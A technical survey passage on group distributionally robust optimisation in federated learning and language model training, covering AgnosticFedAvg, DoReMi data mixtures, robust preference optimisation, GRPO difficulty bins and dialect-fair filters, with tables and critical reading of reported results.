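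In *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a method that reduces both the number of rounds and the size of the messages. They prove a bound on the number of rounds that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of clients, whereas earlier bounds grew as a power of the number of clients. Under the new bound, going from 10 clients to 1,000 takes about nine times as many rounds, but halving the error measure takes 256 times as many.

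In the compressed version, each client sends only part of its gradient and adds what it left out to its next message. Clients multiply the gradient by their current weight before compressing it, because otherwise a later and possibly much larger weight would also multiply the leftover error.

### Grouping clients into domains

A client such as a phone may hold only a few hundred examples, and the learning bound for worst-case training depends on the size of the smallest group. Ro and colleagues therefore minimize the worst loss over a few domains, each of which pools data from many clients. A domain can be a region, in which case each client belongs to one domain, or a type of text such as email, in which case a client can have data from several. If each client's data is a mixture of the domains, no client's expected loss can exceed that of the worst domain. This guarantee does not cover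 someone whose emails are unlike everyone else's, because their data is not such a mixture.

Their algorithm, AgnosticFedAvg, needs one exchange per round. The server sends each participating client the model and a multiplier for every domain, equal to the domain's weight divided by its average number of examples in recent rounds. The client measures its loss on each domain, trains the model with each domain's loss scaled by its multiplier, and returns the new model, the measured losses and its example counts. The server then updates the domain weights with an exponential step. With two domains and a model of a million parameters, this adds eight numbers to the two million needed to send the model both ways.

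The server needs only totals over the clients, so it can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals a sum without revealing the individual entries. This keeps the domains that a particular person's data came from hidden from the server.

Ro and colleagues tested the algorithm on posts by 342,000 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and in a live experiment with Spanish keyboards on millions of devices. The table gives perplexity. The middle column shows models trained only on the domain where FedAvg performed worst, which was answers on Stack Overflow and Argentinian Spanish on the keyboards.

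| Domain | FedAvg, all data | FedAvg, hardest domain only | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow answers | 53.1 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Stack Overflow questions | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.7 |
| Spanish, Argentina | 56.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Spanish, Latin America | 50.5 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| Spanish, United States | 44.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

AgnosticFedAvg had the lowest perplexity on answers and on Argentinian Spanish, which the paper presents as gains for the hardest domain. But on Stack Overflow, the highest perplexity of any domain fell only from 53.1 to 52.7, while perplexity on questions rose by 9.3. On the keyboards, the highest perplexity rose from 56.0 to 60.6 because Latin American Spanish became the hardest domain.

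Minimax training should have moved weight back to Latin American Spanish at that point. The results are close to those of the model trained on Argentinian data alone, so nearly all the weight seems to have stayed on the Argentinian data. One possible cause is that the weights lagged.

The Stack Overflow result also looks like a case of unavoidable loss. Training only on answers barely improved performance on answers, so equalising the two domains mostly meant making performance on questions worse. Answers were already the larger domain, with 78 million of the 136 million training sentences. Excess loss might have been a better objective for both experiments.

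### A softer aim than the worst client

q-fair federated learning, one of the client-level fairness methods that *FUSE* (2026) surveys, avoids the full maximum by raising each client's loss to a power:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_g \frac{p_g}{s+1} \, L_g(\theta)^{s+1}$$

The method is named after its exponent q, written here as s because q stands for the group weights. The gradient of this objective gives client g a weight proportional to p_g L_g^s. Setting s = 0 gives ERM, and the solution approaches minimax as s grows. For two clients with equal amounts of data and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the weights are 0.17 and 0.83 when s = 1, and 0.04 and 0.96 when s = 2.

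In the earlier one-parameter problem with losses θ² and (1 − θ)² + 0.4, setting s to 1 gives θ = 0.604. The worst loss falls to 0.56, from 0.65 under equal weighting. This is more than half of the improvement that minimax achieves, and the average loss rises about a quarter as much as it does under minimax.

The q-fair weights depend on the ratio of the losses. The Kullback–Leibler penalty gives weights that depend on their difference, so it treats losses of 2.2 and 3.0 the same as 0.2 and 1.0. With s = 1, the q-fair weights for 2.2 and 3.0 are 0.42 and 0.58, much closer to equal than those for 0.2 and 1.0. A large loss shared by all clients therefore weakens the protection, and the choice of s has to account for this.

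### Networks without a server

Some networks have no central server, and each client exchanges messages only with its neighbours. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) describes DR-DSGD, an earlier method for such networks that adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty to the worst-case objective. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, gave the first guarantee for the unpenalised objective. Their guarantee also covers the model each client holds, whereas previous ones covered only the average of all the clients' models, which no single client has.

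Finding the worst-case loss of one worker's model would require testing it on every other worker's private data, so the method has each worker test its own model on its own data instead. This introduces little error if the models are nearly the same, so after each update the workers repeatedly average their accumulated gradients with their neighbours' to keep the models close. In one version, a small server stores only the group weights, receives one loss from each worker and returns one weight to each. In the other, each worker also keeps its own copy of the group weights.

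The proof assumes convex losses between 0 and 1, bounded gradients and a network with a path between every pair of workers. With enough averaging, each worker's error shrinks as √(log m / T) for m workers and T updates, the same rate as the best centralised methods. The number of exchanges this averaging requires per update depends on the network. In a ring, where information travels slowly, it grows slightly faster than the number of workers.

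Bai and colleagues trained linear classifiers on census records, handwritten digits and features of small photographs, with the workers connected in a ring. They measured the lowest accuracy of any worker's model on any worker's test data. In the version without a server, their method generally learned faster and reached a higher worst-worker accuracy than DR-DSGD and another penalised method. This measure favours a method that directly targets the worst worker, since penalised methods give up some of that protection by design. Three exchanges per update generally worked better than one but tripled the number of messages.

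### Protecting against changes within clients

The November 2026 paper *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* aims to protect against changes within each client's data. It combines DRFA's client sampling and snapshots with a step like that of Konti, Shen and colleagues, which shifts each example to raise its loss and penalises the distance it moves. Each client has its own penalty, so a client with little data can guard against larger changes.

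The convergence proof requires a convex loss and penalties strong enough that each shifted example has a single best position. It also shows how much drift weakens the error bound. With about T^(1/8) local steps per round, where T is the total number of steps, the bound shrinks as T^(−3/8), compared with T^(−1/2) as the number of local steps approaches one. For T = 6,561, this means three local steps per round and 2,187 rounds.

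The test used six simulated clients that predicted demand in markets at different stages. The client for emerging markets had 600 training examples, and the client for volatile late markets had 25. In deployment, the proportions were reversed, so the late-market client supplied 60% of the cases. The data within most clients also shifted. The table gives each method's mean squared error in deployment over ten repetitions, with the same number of rounds for every method.

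| Method | Protects against | Error |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Neither change | 0.0321 ± 0.0022 |
| Agnostic federated learning | Client proportions | 0.0157 ± 0.0020 |
| DRFA | Client proportions | 0.0146 ± 0.0026 |
| Earlier method with one penalty for all clients | Both | 0.0150 ± 0.0019 |
| New method | Both | 0.0133 ± 0.0029 |

Most of the improvement comes from the client weights, which cut the error by more than half. Protection within clients adds much less, and the differences among the robust methods are smaller than the variation between repetitions. The new method also applied its weakest penalties to the late-market clients, which dominated the test. Weak penalties are sensible for clients with little data, but the result might have been different if the clients with the least data had mattered less in the test. When the client proportions stayed as they were in training, FedAvg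 had the lowest error.

### Clients that report false losses

Worst-case weighting relies on the losses that clients report, so a client can gain weight by overstating its loss. Suppose 100 clients start with equal weights, and 99 of them truthfully report a loss of 1 in every round. If the last one always reports 5, then with an exponential update and a step size of 0.1, it holds about 36% of the total weight after ten rounds. Under FedAvg with equal amounts of data, it would keep 1%. Secure aggregation makes the false reports harder to notice because it reveals only the sum of all reports to the server. Capping the reported losses or the weights would reduce the damage, but it would also reduce the help for a client whose loss really is high.

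The usual defences against attackers look for unusual updates. *Fairis* (2026) explains that Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours and discards outliers, while other rules take the median of each parameter or trim its extreme values. An honest client with unusual data can look just like an attacker under these rules. If nine clients want to raise a parameter by 1 and a minority client wants to lower it by 2, the average change is +0.7, but the median is +1, the same as it would be without the minority client.

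Fairness methods make this conflict worse because they enlarge the updates of clients with high losses. *FUSE* points out that a filter on update size therefore suppresses the clients that the fairness method is meant to protect. It instead screens updates by the mixture of classes behind them, which remains recognisable after the fairness weighting changes their size.

*FedPCA* (2025) examined the same problem with honest mistakes. It compared the weights of clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels. Both kinds of client had higher losses than ordinary clients, so loss alone cannot separate them, as was also the case when groups were unknown. Fair training raised the weights of both. Adding a method that guards against wrong labels lowered both again, so the clients with rare data lost much of their protection.

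An attacker can also avoid looking unusual. *Fairis* describes attacks that keep overall accuracy close to normal and damage only the model's fairness between groups, which distance-based rules do not measure. It weights clients by a fairness score instead. *Ditto* (2020) studies both dishonest devices and uneven performance across devices, and proposes personalisation, where each device gets its own version of the model. Mohri and colleagues suggest a simple form of this, which averages the predictions of the shared model and a model trained on the client's own data, with a weight on each. A client with unusual data then depends less on its influence over the shared model, but it needs enough data to train its own.

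### Privacy noise and small groups

Keeping data on the client does not guarantee privacy, because a trained model can still reveal details of its training examples. Differential privacy limits this. A training method satisfies it if replacing any one example barely changes the probability of any outcome:

$$P(M(D) \in O) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in O) + \delta$$

Here D and D′ are datasets that differ in one example, M is the training method, O is any set of possible models, and δ is a very small number. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum.

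Both steps work against small groups. Suppose one of two groups has 1% of the data and a group weight of 0.5. Each of its examples should count 99 times as much as one from the other group. If all gradients have a length of 0.5 before weighting, the weighted lengths are 25 and about 0.25. Clipping to a length of 1 leaves the large group's gradients unchanged but cuts the small group's from 25 to 1, so its examples count only about four times as much. The noise is the same size whichever group an example comes from, so it can obscure the small group's small contribution.

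*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, February 2026) proposes changing how often each group is sampled instead of the size of its gradients. If a group has a weight of 0.5, half of each batch comes from it. Frequent sampling reveals more about each of the group's members, so the method lowers that group's clipping threshold until the privacy loss per step is within the allowed limit. It adds noise once to the sum of the gradients over all groups, and also clips and adds noise to the losses that determine the group weights.

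They compared the method with ordinary DP-SGD and with DP-SGD on reweighted losses, all at ε = 1, on three datasets. One contained handwritten digits with few eights. In CelebA, the task was to predict people's gender, with groups based on gender and blond hair. In the third, the task was to identify fraudulent bank account applications, with groups based on fraud and age. The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by accuracy averaged over groups.

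| Method | Digits | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4% / 84.8% | 16.7% / 67.8% | 0.9% / 50.0% |
| DP-SGD, reweighted losses | 62.8% / 74.7% | 28.3% / 72.5% | 44.9% / 56.2% |
| Adaptive sampling and clipping | 75.2% / 86.3% | 64.4% / 75.9% | 46.3% / 57.8% |

The adaptive method was clearly better on digits and CelebA. On bank fraud, its lead over reweighted losses was within the variation between runs. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues conclude that the method does not sacrifice average accuracy, but their average counts each group equally. DP-SGD labelled almost every application as honest. If fraud is rare, its accuracy over all applications would therefore be much higher than 50%, and the adaptive method's might well be lower.

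Over a long training run, a group's clipping threshold is inversely proportional to how often the method samples that group, so the most the group can contribute to a step depends only on its size. Other groups can therefore still overwhelm a very small one. The privacy guarantee covers a person's features and label, but not which group they belong to.

The experiments used centralized data, and federated learning can worsen the conflict between privacy and worst-group performance. A person's phone may hold hundreds of examples, so a useful privacy guarantee has to hide the whole client, which means the model must be almost the same whether or not that client took part. But worst-client training may need to change the model substantially to help that client. Grouping many clients into each domain reduces the conflict, because the model can adapt to a domain without depending much on any one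 client.

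## Data mixtures, preferences and reasoning in language models

Developers usually train a language model in stages and can apply group DRO at several of them. In pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, the groups are usually sources, such as Wikipedia or computer code. Some later stages fit the model to people's preferences, and the groups can then be populations that want different answers. Others train it to solve problems, where the groups can be levels of difficulty. Giving more weight to a population can protect its members, but developers often give more weight to a source or difficulty level to get a better model from the same amount of computing.

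### Robustness to topics

The topic method in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* was meant to protect against the harm that adding other kinds of text to the training data can do. The paper's experiments kept the number of restaurant reviews fixed at 500,000 sentences and varied the amount of news added to them. A model trained on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, compared with the 43 reported earlier for a corpus that was nine-tenths news. Training length was the same for both, so the model trained on the mixed corpus also saw each review only a tenth as often. A little news did no harm, and it helped slightly when reviews made up 70% of the corpus, but performance on reviews worsened when their share fell below about 40%.

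The topic method's gain of 5.5 points therefore recovered half of the loss. An automatic topic model sorted the sentences by the words they contained, and the result was close to that of a version given each sentence's true source. Perplexity also fell by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. But the gains were mainly on typical sentences about food and service. Ordinary training still did better on reviews that mentioned an accident or an address, so protecting a topic does not necessarily protect unusual examples within it.

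### DoReMi's three steps

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach to make training more efficient. It runs group DRO on a small model to set the proportion of each source in a large model's training data, then discards the small model.

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model. Record the group weights at every step and average them.
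3. Draw a new dataset in which each source's share equals its average weight, and train the large model, with 8 billion parameters, on it in the ordinary way.

The first two steps took 8% as much computing as the third. The second step sets any negative excess loss to zero, separately for each token (a word or part of a word). If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next, the average excess loss is zero, but the method uses 0.25. The weights therefore depend partly on how much the two models' losses differ on individual tokens, not only on which model is better overall.

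Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The table gives the shares of six of them.

| Source | Default share | DoReMi, 280M proxy | DoReMi, 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| Selected web pages (OpenWebText2) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Medical abstracts (PubMed) | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
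| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 4.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The large model trained with the mixture weights from the 280M proxy averaged 26.6% accuracy on five tests, compared with 20.0% for the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, even those that lost most of their data. For example, the average loss per token on scientific papers fell from 1.64 to 1.38.

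DoReMi reduced the loss on the worst source from 1.71 to 1.46 and the average over sources from 1.64 to 1.40, so the gap between them hardly changed. This improvement across sources fits DoReMi's goal of efficient training.

### How a source can gain from having less data

Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text takes few examples to learn, and that very unpredictable text offers little to learn. Both can then give up data to sources in between. They illustrate this with three sources that use only three words. Source 1 always uses the first word. Source 2 uses the words with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and source 3 uses all three equally often. The learner starts by assuming that the words are equally likely and gives this assumption the weight of one observation. After n examples from a source, the expected squared error of its estimates is

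$$\frac{nH + \Delta}{(n+1)^2}$$

where H measures how unpredictable the source is and Δ is the squared distance between the starting assumption and the truth. For source 3 the assumption is already correct, so Δ is zero and examples only add noise. If the three sources share 500 examples equally, the errors for sources 2 and 3 are about 0.0027 and 0.0040. DoReMi gave source 1 a weight of 39%, source 2 61% and source 3 nothing. The errors then fall to 0.0015 and zero, and the tiny error for source 1 falls as well.

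Real sources also share vocabulary and facts, so data from one can help with another. This may be why the model improved on Wikipedia-related questions even though Wikipedia's share fell.

### Where DoReMi was less reliable

The 1B proxy gave quite different weights, with the largest on selected web pages instead of general web text. An 8B model trained with these weights averaged 22.4% accuracy, better than with the default mixture but well below the result with the smaller proxy. Xie and colleagues suggest that several locally optimal mixtures may exist. When the proxy and the final model were the same size, perplexity improved on an average of 18 of the 22 sources, so the method does not guarantee lower perplexity on every source.

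The proxy models test more directly whether group DRO protects the worst-performing group, because they were trained to minimise the worst excess loss.

| Model size | Worst-source loss, ordinary training | Worst-source loss, group DRO proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 280M | 2.39 | 2.33 |
| 510M | 2.14 | 2.23 |
| 760M | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| 1B | 1.94 | 2.11 |

Group DRO lowered the worst loss only for the smallest model. At 1B, the proxy model did worse than an ordinarily trained model on every one of the 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect that weighting the losses trains a large model less well than changing how often each source appears. Using raw loss to set the weights did even worse. At 280M, the resulting mixture raised the worst-source loss from 2.39 to 2.66, which is consistent with the earlier argument for using excess loss.

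On a second collection, the GLaM dataset, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as using equal shares of each domain. A second round, with a new reference model trained on the first round's mixture, matched a mixture that developers had tuned on some of the test tasks.

### Comparisons with simpler mixtures

Sampling all sources equally needs no extra training runs, and DoReMi does not reliably beat it. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. The table shows test perplexity averaged over the sources, and the change from equal sampling for DoReMi and for Aioli, the method the paper introduces.

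| Sources | Equal shares | DoReMi | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| ArXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| CommonCrawl web text, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi did better than equal shares on three combinations and worse on the three that included code from GitHub. Four other methods from earlier work also failed to beat equal shares every time. Chen, Hu and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption about how sources affect one another. Write the predicted fall in the loss on source i as

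$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j$$

where p_j is the share of source j in the next stretch of training and A_ij says how much data from source j helps with source i. DoReMi's update amounts to setting A_ij to zero whenever i and j differ, as if web text could not help with Wikipedia. Aioli estimates these effects during training, by switching briefly between mixtures and measuring how each source's loss responds.

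DoReMi's weights also depended on the length of the runs used to learn them. When Chen, Hu and colleagues learned the weights on runs about a quarter as long, the resulting mixtures were better. Perplexity averaged over sources fell from 41.3 to 37.8 on GitHub and C4, and from 48.5 to 42.7 on CommonCrawl, GitHub and Wikipedia. However, the models were small, and the averages do not show how the worst source fared.

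DoReMi's large gains on The Pile may have a simple explanation. *RegMix* (2024) compares average scores on a set of tasks for models trained on different mixtures:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| The Pile's default mixture | 39.5 ± 0.3 |
| DoReMi's mixture | 41.1 ± 0.3 |
| General web text only | 41.2 ± 0.3 |
| RegMix's mixture | 41.5 ± 0.2 |

Training on web text alone did as well as training on DoReMi's mixture, so most of DoReMi's gain over the default mixture could come from its larger share of web text. RegMix trains many tiny models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. That mixture was 87% web text.

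The methods rank in a similar order in the newest comparison. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RegMix-D*, trained 1B models on 25 billion tokens from 17 of The Pile's sources. Over 13 tasks, the average score was 44.8 for the default mixture, 47.1 for DoReMi and 47.4 for RegMix. Their own method, which changes the mixture five times during training, scored between 47.9 and 48.4. It chooses each mixture only by its predicted loss on general web text, so legal or medical text counts only as far as it lowers that loss.

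DoReMi has thus become a standard baseline, and *CausalMix* (2026) is another recent paper that uses it. DoReMi improves on a poor hand-made mixture with little compute, but weighting all domains equally or training on web text alone takes even less, so both are worth trying first. Research on worst-case weighting during pretraining continues, but results are still judged by average performance. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* includes a preliminary test that continued pretraining a 1.3B model with a penalised form of the weight update, and it reports average accuracy over tasks.

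### Groups of people who want different answers

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards whichever of two answers to a prompt people prefer. If people disagree, training on their average preference favours the majority. Suppose three-quarters of users want answer A to a question and the rest want answer B. Each user's reward is 1 for the answer they want and 0 for the other. Always giving A has the highest average reward, 0.75, but gives the minority a reward of 0. Giving each answer half the time raises the worst-off group's reward to 0.5, the highest possible, but lowers the average to 0.5.

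MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims for the highest worst-group reward. According to Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, it learns a separate reward function for each subpopulation and then trains one model against all of them. The objective has the form

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

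Here π is the model, r_g(x, y) is group g's estimated reward for answer y to prompt x, and the last term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, π_ref.

Ramesh and colleagues propose a different method, group robust preference optimization, which adds the user's group to the prompt. The model can then give answer A to one group and answer B to the other, and both rewards can reach 1. As with the hospital records, the trade-off can disappear when the input reveals the group. A group can still do badly if it has little data or its preferences are hard to learn, and the worst-case objective may help in those cases.

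The method does without separate reward functions. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻ than it did at the start:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The objective is to minimise the largest group loss:

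$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_g\big[-\log \sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The group weights follow the usual exponential update. When training starts, π and π_ref are the same model, so h is zero and every group has a loss of log 2. The weights therefore respond to how slowly a group improves, not to how badly the model served it at the start.

In simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs, the method had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary training and fixed weights based on group size. Fixed weights came closest to the method when the groups differed only in size, and had no effect when the groups were equally large but had different preferences.

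For the test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues used survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, to choose the most common answer in the country named in the prompt. They replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss because DPO tends to make a model too certain of the preferred answer. Over five runs, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the ordinary version, and its losses differed less between countries.

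The two countries with the lowest initial accuracy gained weight during training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 examples. China, with only 309, lost weight. Weighting by size would then have favoured the wrong countries.

The experiment protects whole countries, but not people who disagree with most others in their country. Each training pair contrasted a country's most popular answer with another chosen at random, so a country split 51 to 49 looked the same as a nearly unanimous one. Ramesh and colleagues also report that the method has no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

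### Problems grouped by difficulty

Models can learn mathematics without human preferences, because a program can check the answers. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times. The attempts at one problem form a rollout group, and GRPO scores each attempt by comparing its reward r_j with the others in that group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

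If one of four attempts is correct, it scores about +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four fail or all four succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A rollout group is a set of repeated attempts at one prompt, not a group in the sense of group DRO. (Ramesh and colleagues also abbreviate their preference method to GRPO, but the two methods are unrelated.) *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with group DRO. Its method, Prompt-GDRO, records how often the model solves each problem in at least one of eight attempts and sorts the problems by this rate into bins, which serve as the groups. A bin with a high average loss gets more weight, however few problems it contains. A problem changes bins only when its rate has clearly crossed a boundary.

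They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,100 problems. The table gives the relative gain over ordinary GRPO in pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of eight attempts. Their other method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many attempts each bin gets while keeping the average fixed. It does not change the problem weights.

| Model | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|
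| 1.7B | +9.7% | +10.6% |
| 4B | +13.1% | +10.6% |
| 8B | +9.0% | +9.2% |

These gains are relative, so a 13.1% gain would take a model from solving 50% of the problems to solving about 56.6%. Someone who asks for only one answer may gain less, because pass@8 counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct.

Prompt-GDRO makes training more efficient, but it does not protect a fixed set of problems. A bin for problems that the model solves less than 10% of the time has a low success rate by definition, and the rate stays low as the model improves because problems leave the bin once they pass that threshold. Progress must therefore be measured by overall scores or by the number of problems left in the hardest bins.

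The loss that sets the weights is also only loosely related to difficulty. It combines GRPO's training loss with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The scores in a rollout group add up to zero, so for newly sampled attempts only the penalty remains, whether most were right or wrong. In the experiments, the extra weight went mostly to problems the model solved some of the time. This makes sense for efficiency, because extra weight has no effect on a problem whose scores are all zero.

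Rollout-GDRO applies a similar logic to the number of attempts at each problem. More attempts make the training signal more reliable, and the signal varies most on problems where some attempts succeed and others fail. Panaganti and colleagues show that the best number of attempts grows with the square root of the signal's variance, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many attempts.

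### When the worst group keeps changing

The worst group can change many times during fine-tuning. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted these changes after smoothing out short-term noise. Per 1,000 training steps, the worst data source changed an average of 41 times when models learned from example answers, 31 times when they learned from preferences and 20 times in reinforcement learning. Individual experiments ranged from 0 to 124 changes.

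Weights based on all past losses would lag behind such changes, and measuring every source's loss at every step takes a lot of computation. Zang and colleagues instead train on one source at a time, choosing the one with the highest estimated loss plus an allowance for uncertainty. Older measurements count for less, so the allowance grows while a source isn't chosen, and the algorithm eventually returns to that source even if its last measured loss was low. If old measurements count 1% less after each step, the allowance grows by about 41% over 69 steps without a new measurement.

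For convex losses, they prove a bound on how far the worst source's loss exceeds the minimax value, averaged over training. With K sources and T steps, and ignoring logarithms, the bound shrinks as

$$\Big(\frac{K}{T}\Big)^{1/4}$$

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps, compared with four times for the usual group DRO bound. The rate is slower because the method has the harder task of tracking whichever source is currently worst using outdated measurements. Zang and colleagues report better worst-group results than standard sampling in all three kinds of fine-tuning, with almost no extra computation.

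The method compares raw losses, despite the word "regret" in the title, so noisy sources and outliers can dominate it, as they can with plain group DRO. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses the same weakness when training one model on feedback from several others.

### Tests on languages and dialects

Languages and dialects correspond more closely to groups of users than text sources do. Plain group DRO can harm the group it is supposed to help. In one speech-recognition test in *CTC-DRO*, the character error rate for Cantonese, the worst-performing language, rose from 66.9% under ordinary training to 105.4% under group DRO. The rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors. The average across languages rose from 19.5% to 38.8%. To keep training stable, CTC-DRO compares groups on matched lengths of audio and smooths the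 weight update so that one language is less likely to receive nearly all the weight.

Adaptive sampling can also identify languages that lack data without a list of them in advance. In *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026), two quite different sampling rules selected roughly the same five languages for extra training. For Gemma 2 9B, all of them except Malay were languages with little available text. For the older model XLM-R, the selected languages also included better-resourced ones such as Hebrew, so which languages need extra training depends partly on the model. Extra training may not improve performance, and only a score for the worst-served language can confirm that it has improved.

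An August 2026 study of dialects separates the effect of balanced data from that of the worst-case objective. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, examined filters that screen requests to image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, but 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. They retrained this filter on six varieties of English, with 12 groups that combined a variety with a label (harmful or harmless), and compared three ways of training on the same unbalanced data:

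- random batches with the average loss
- batches with equal numbers from each group on average, and the average loss
- balanced batches with group DRO's worst-group loss

Training on balanced batches with the average loss is the same as upweighting. Based on ten runs, Kim and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the balanced batches rather than the worst-group objective. The dialect prompts were machine translations. Back-translation suggested that they had kept their meaning, but the result still needs to be tested on text written by speakers of these dialects.
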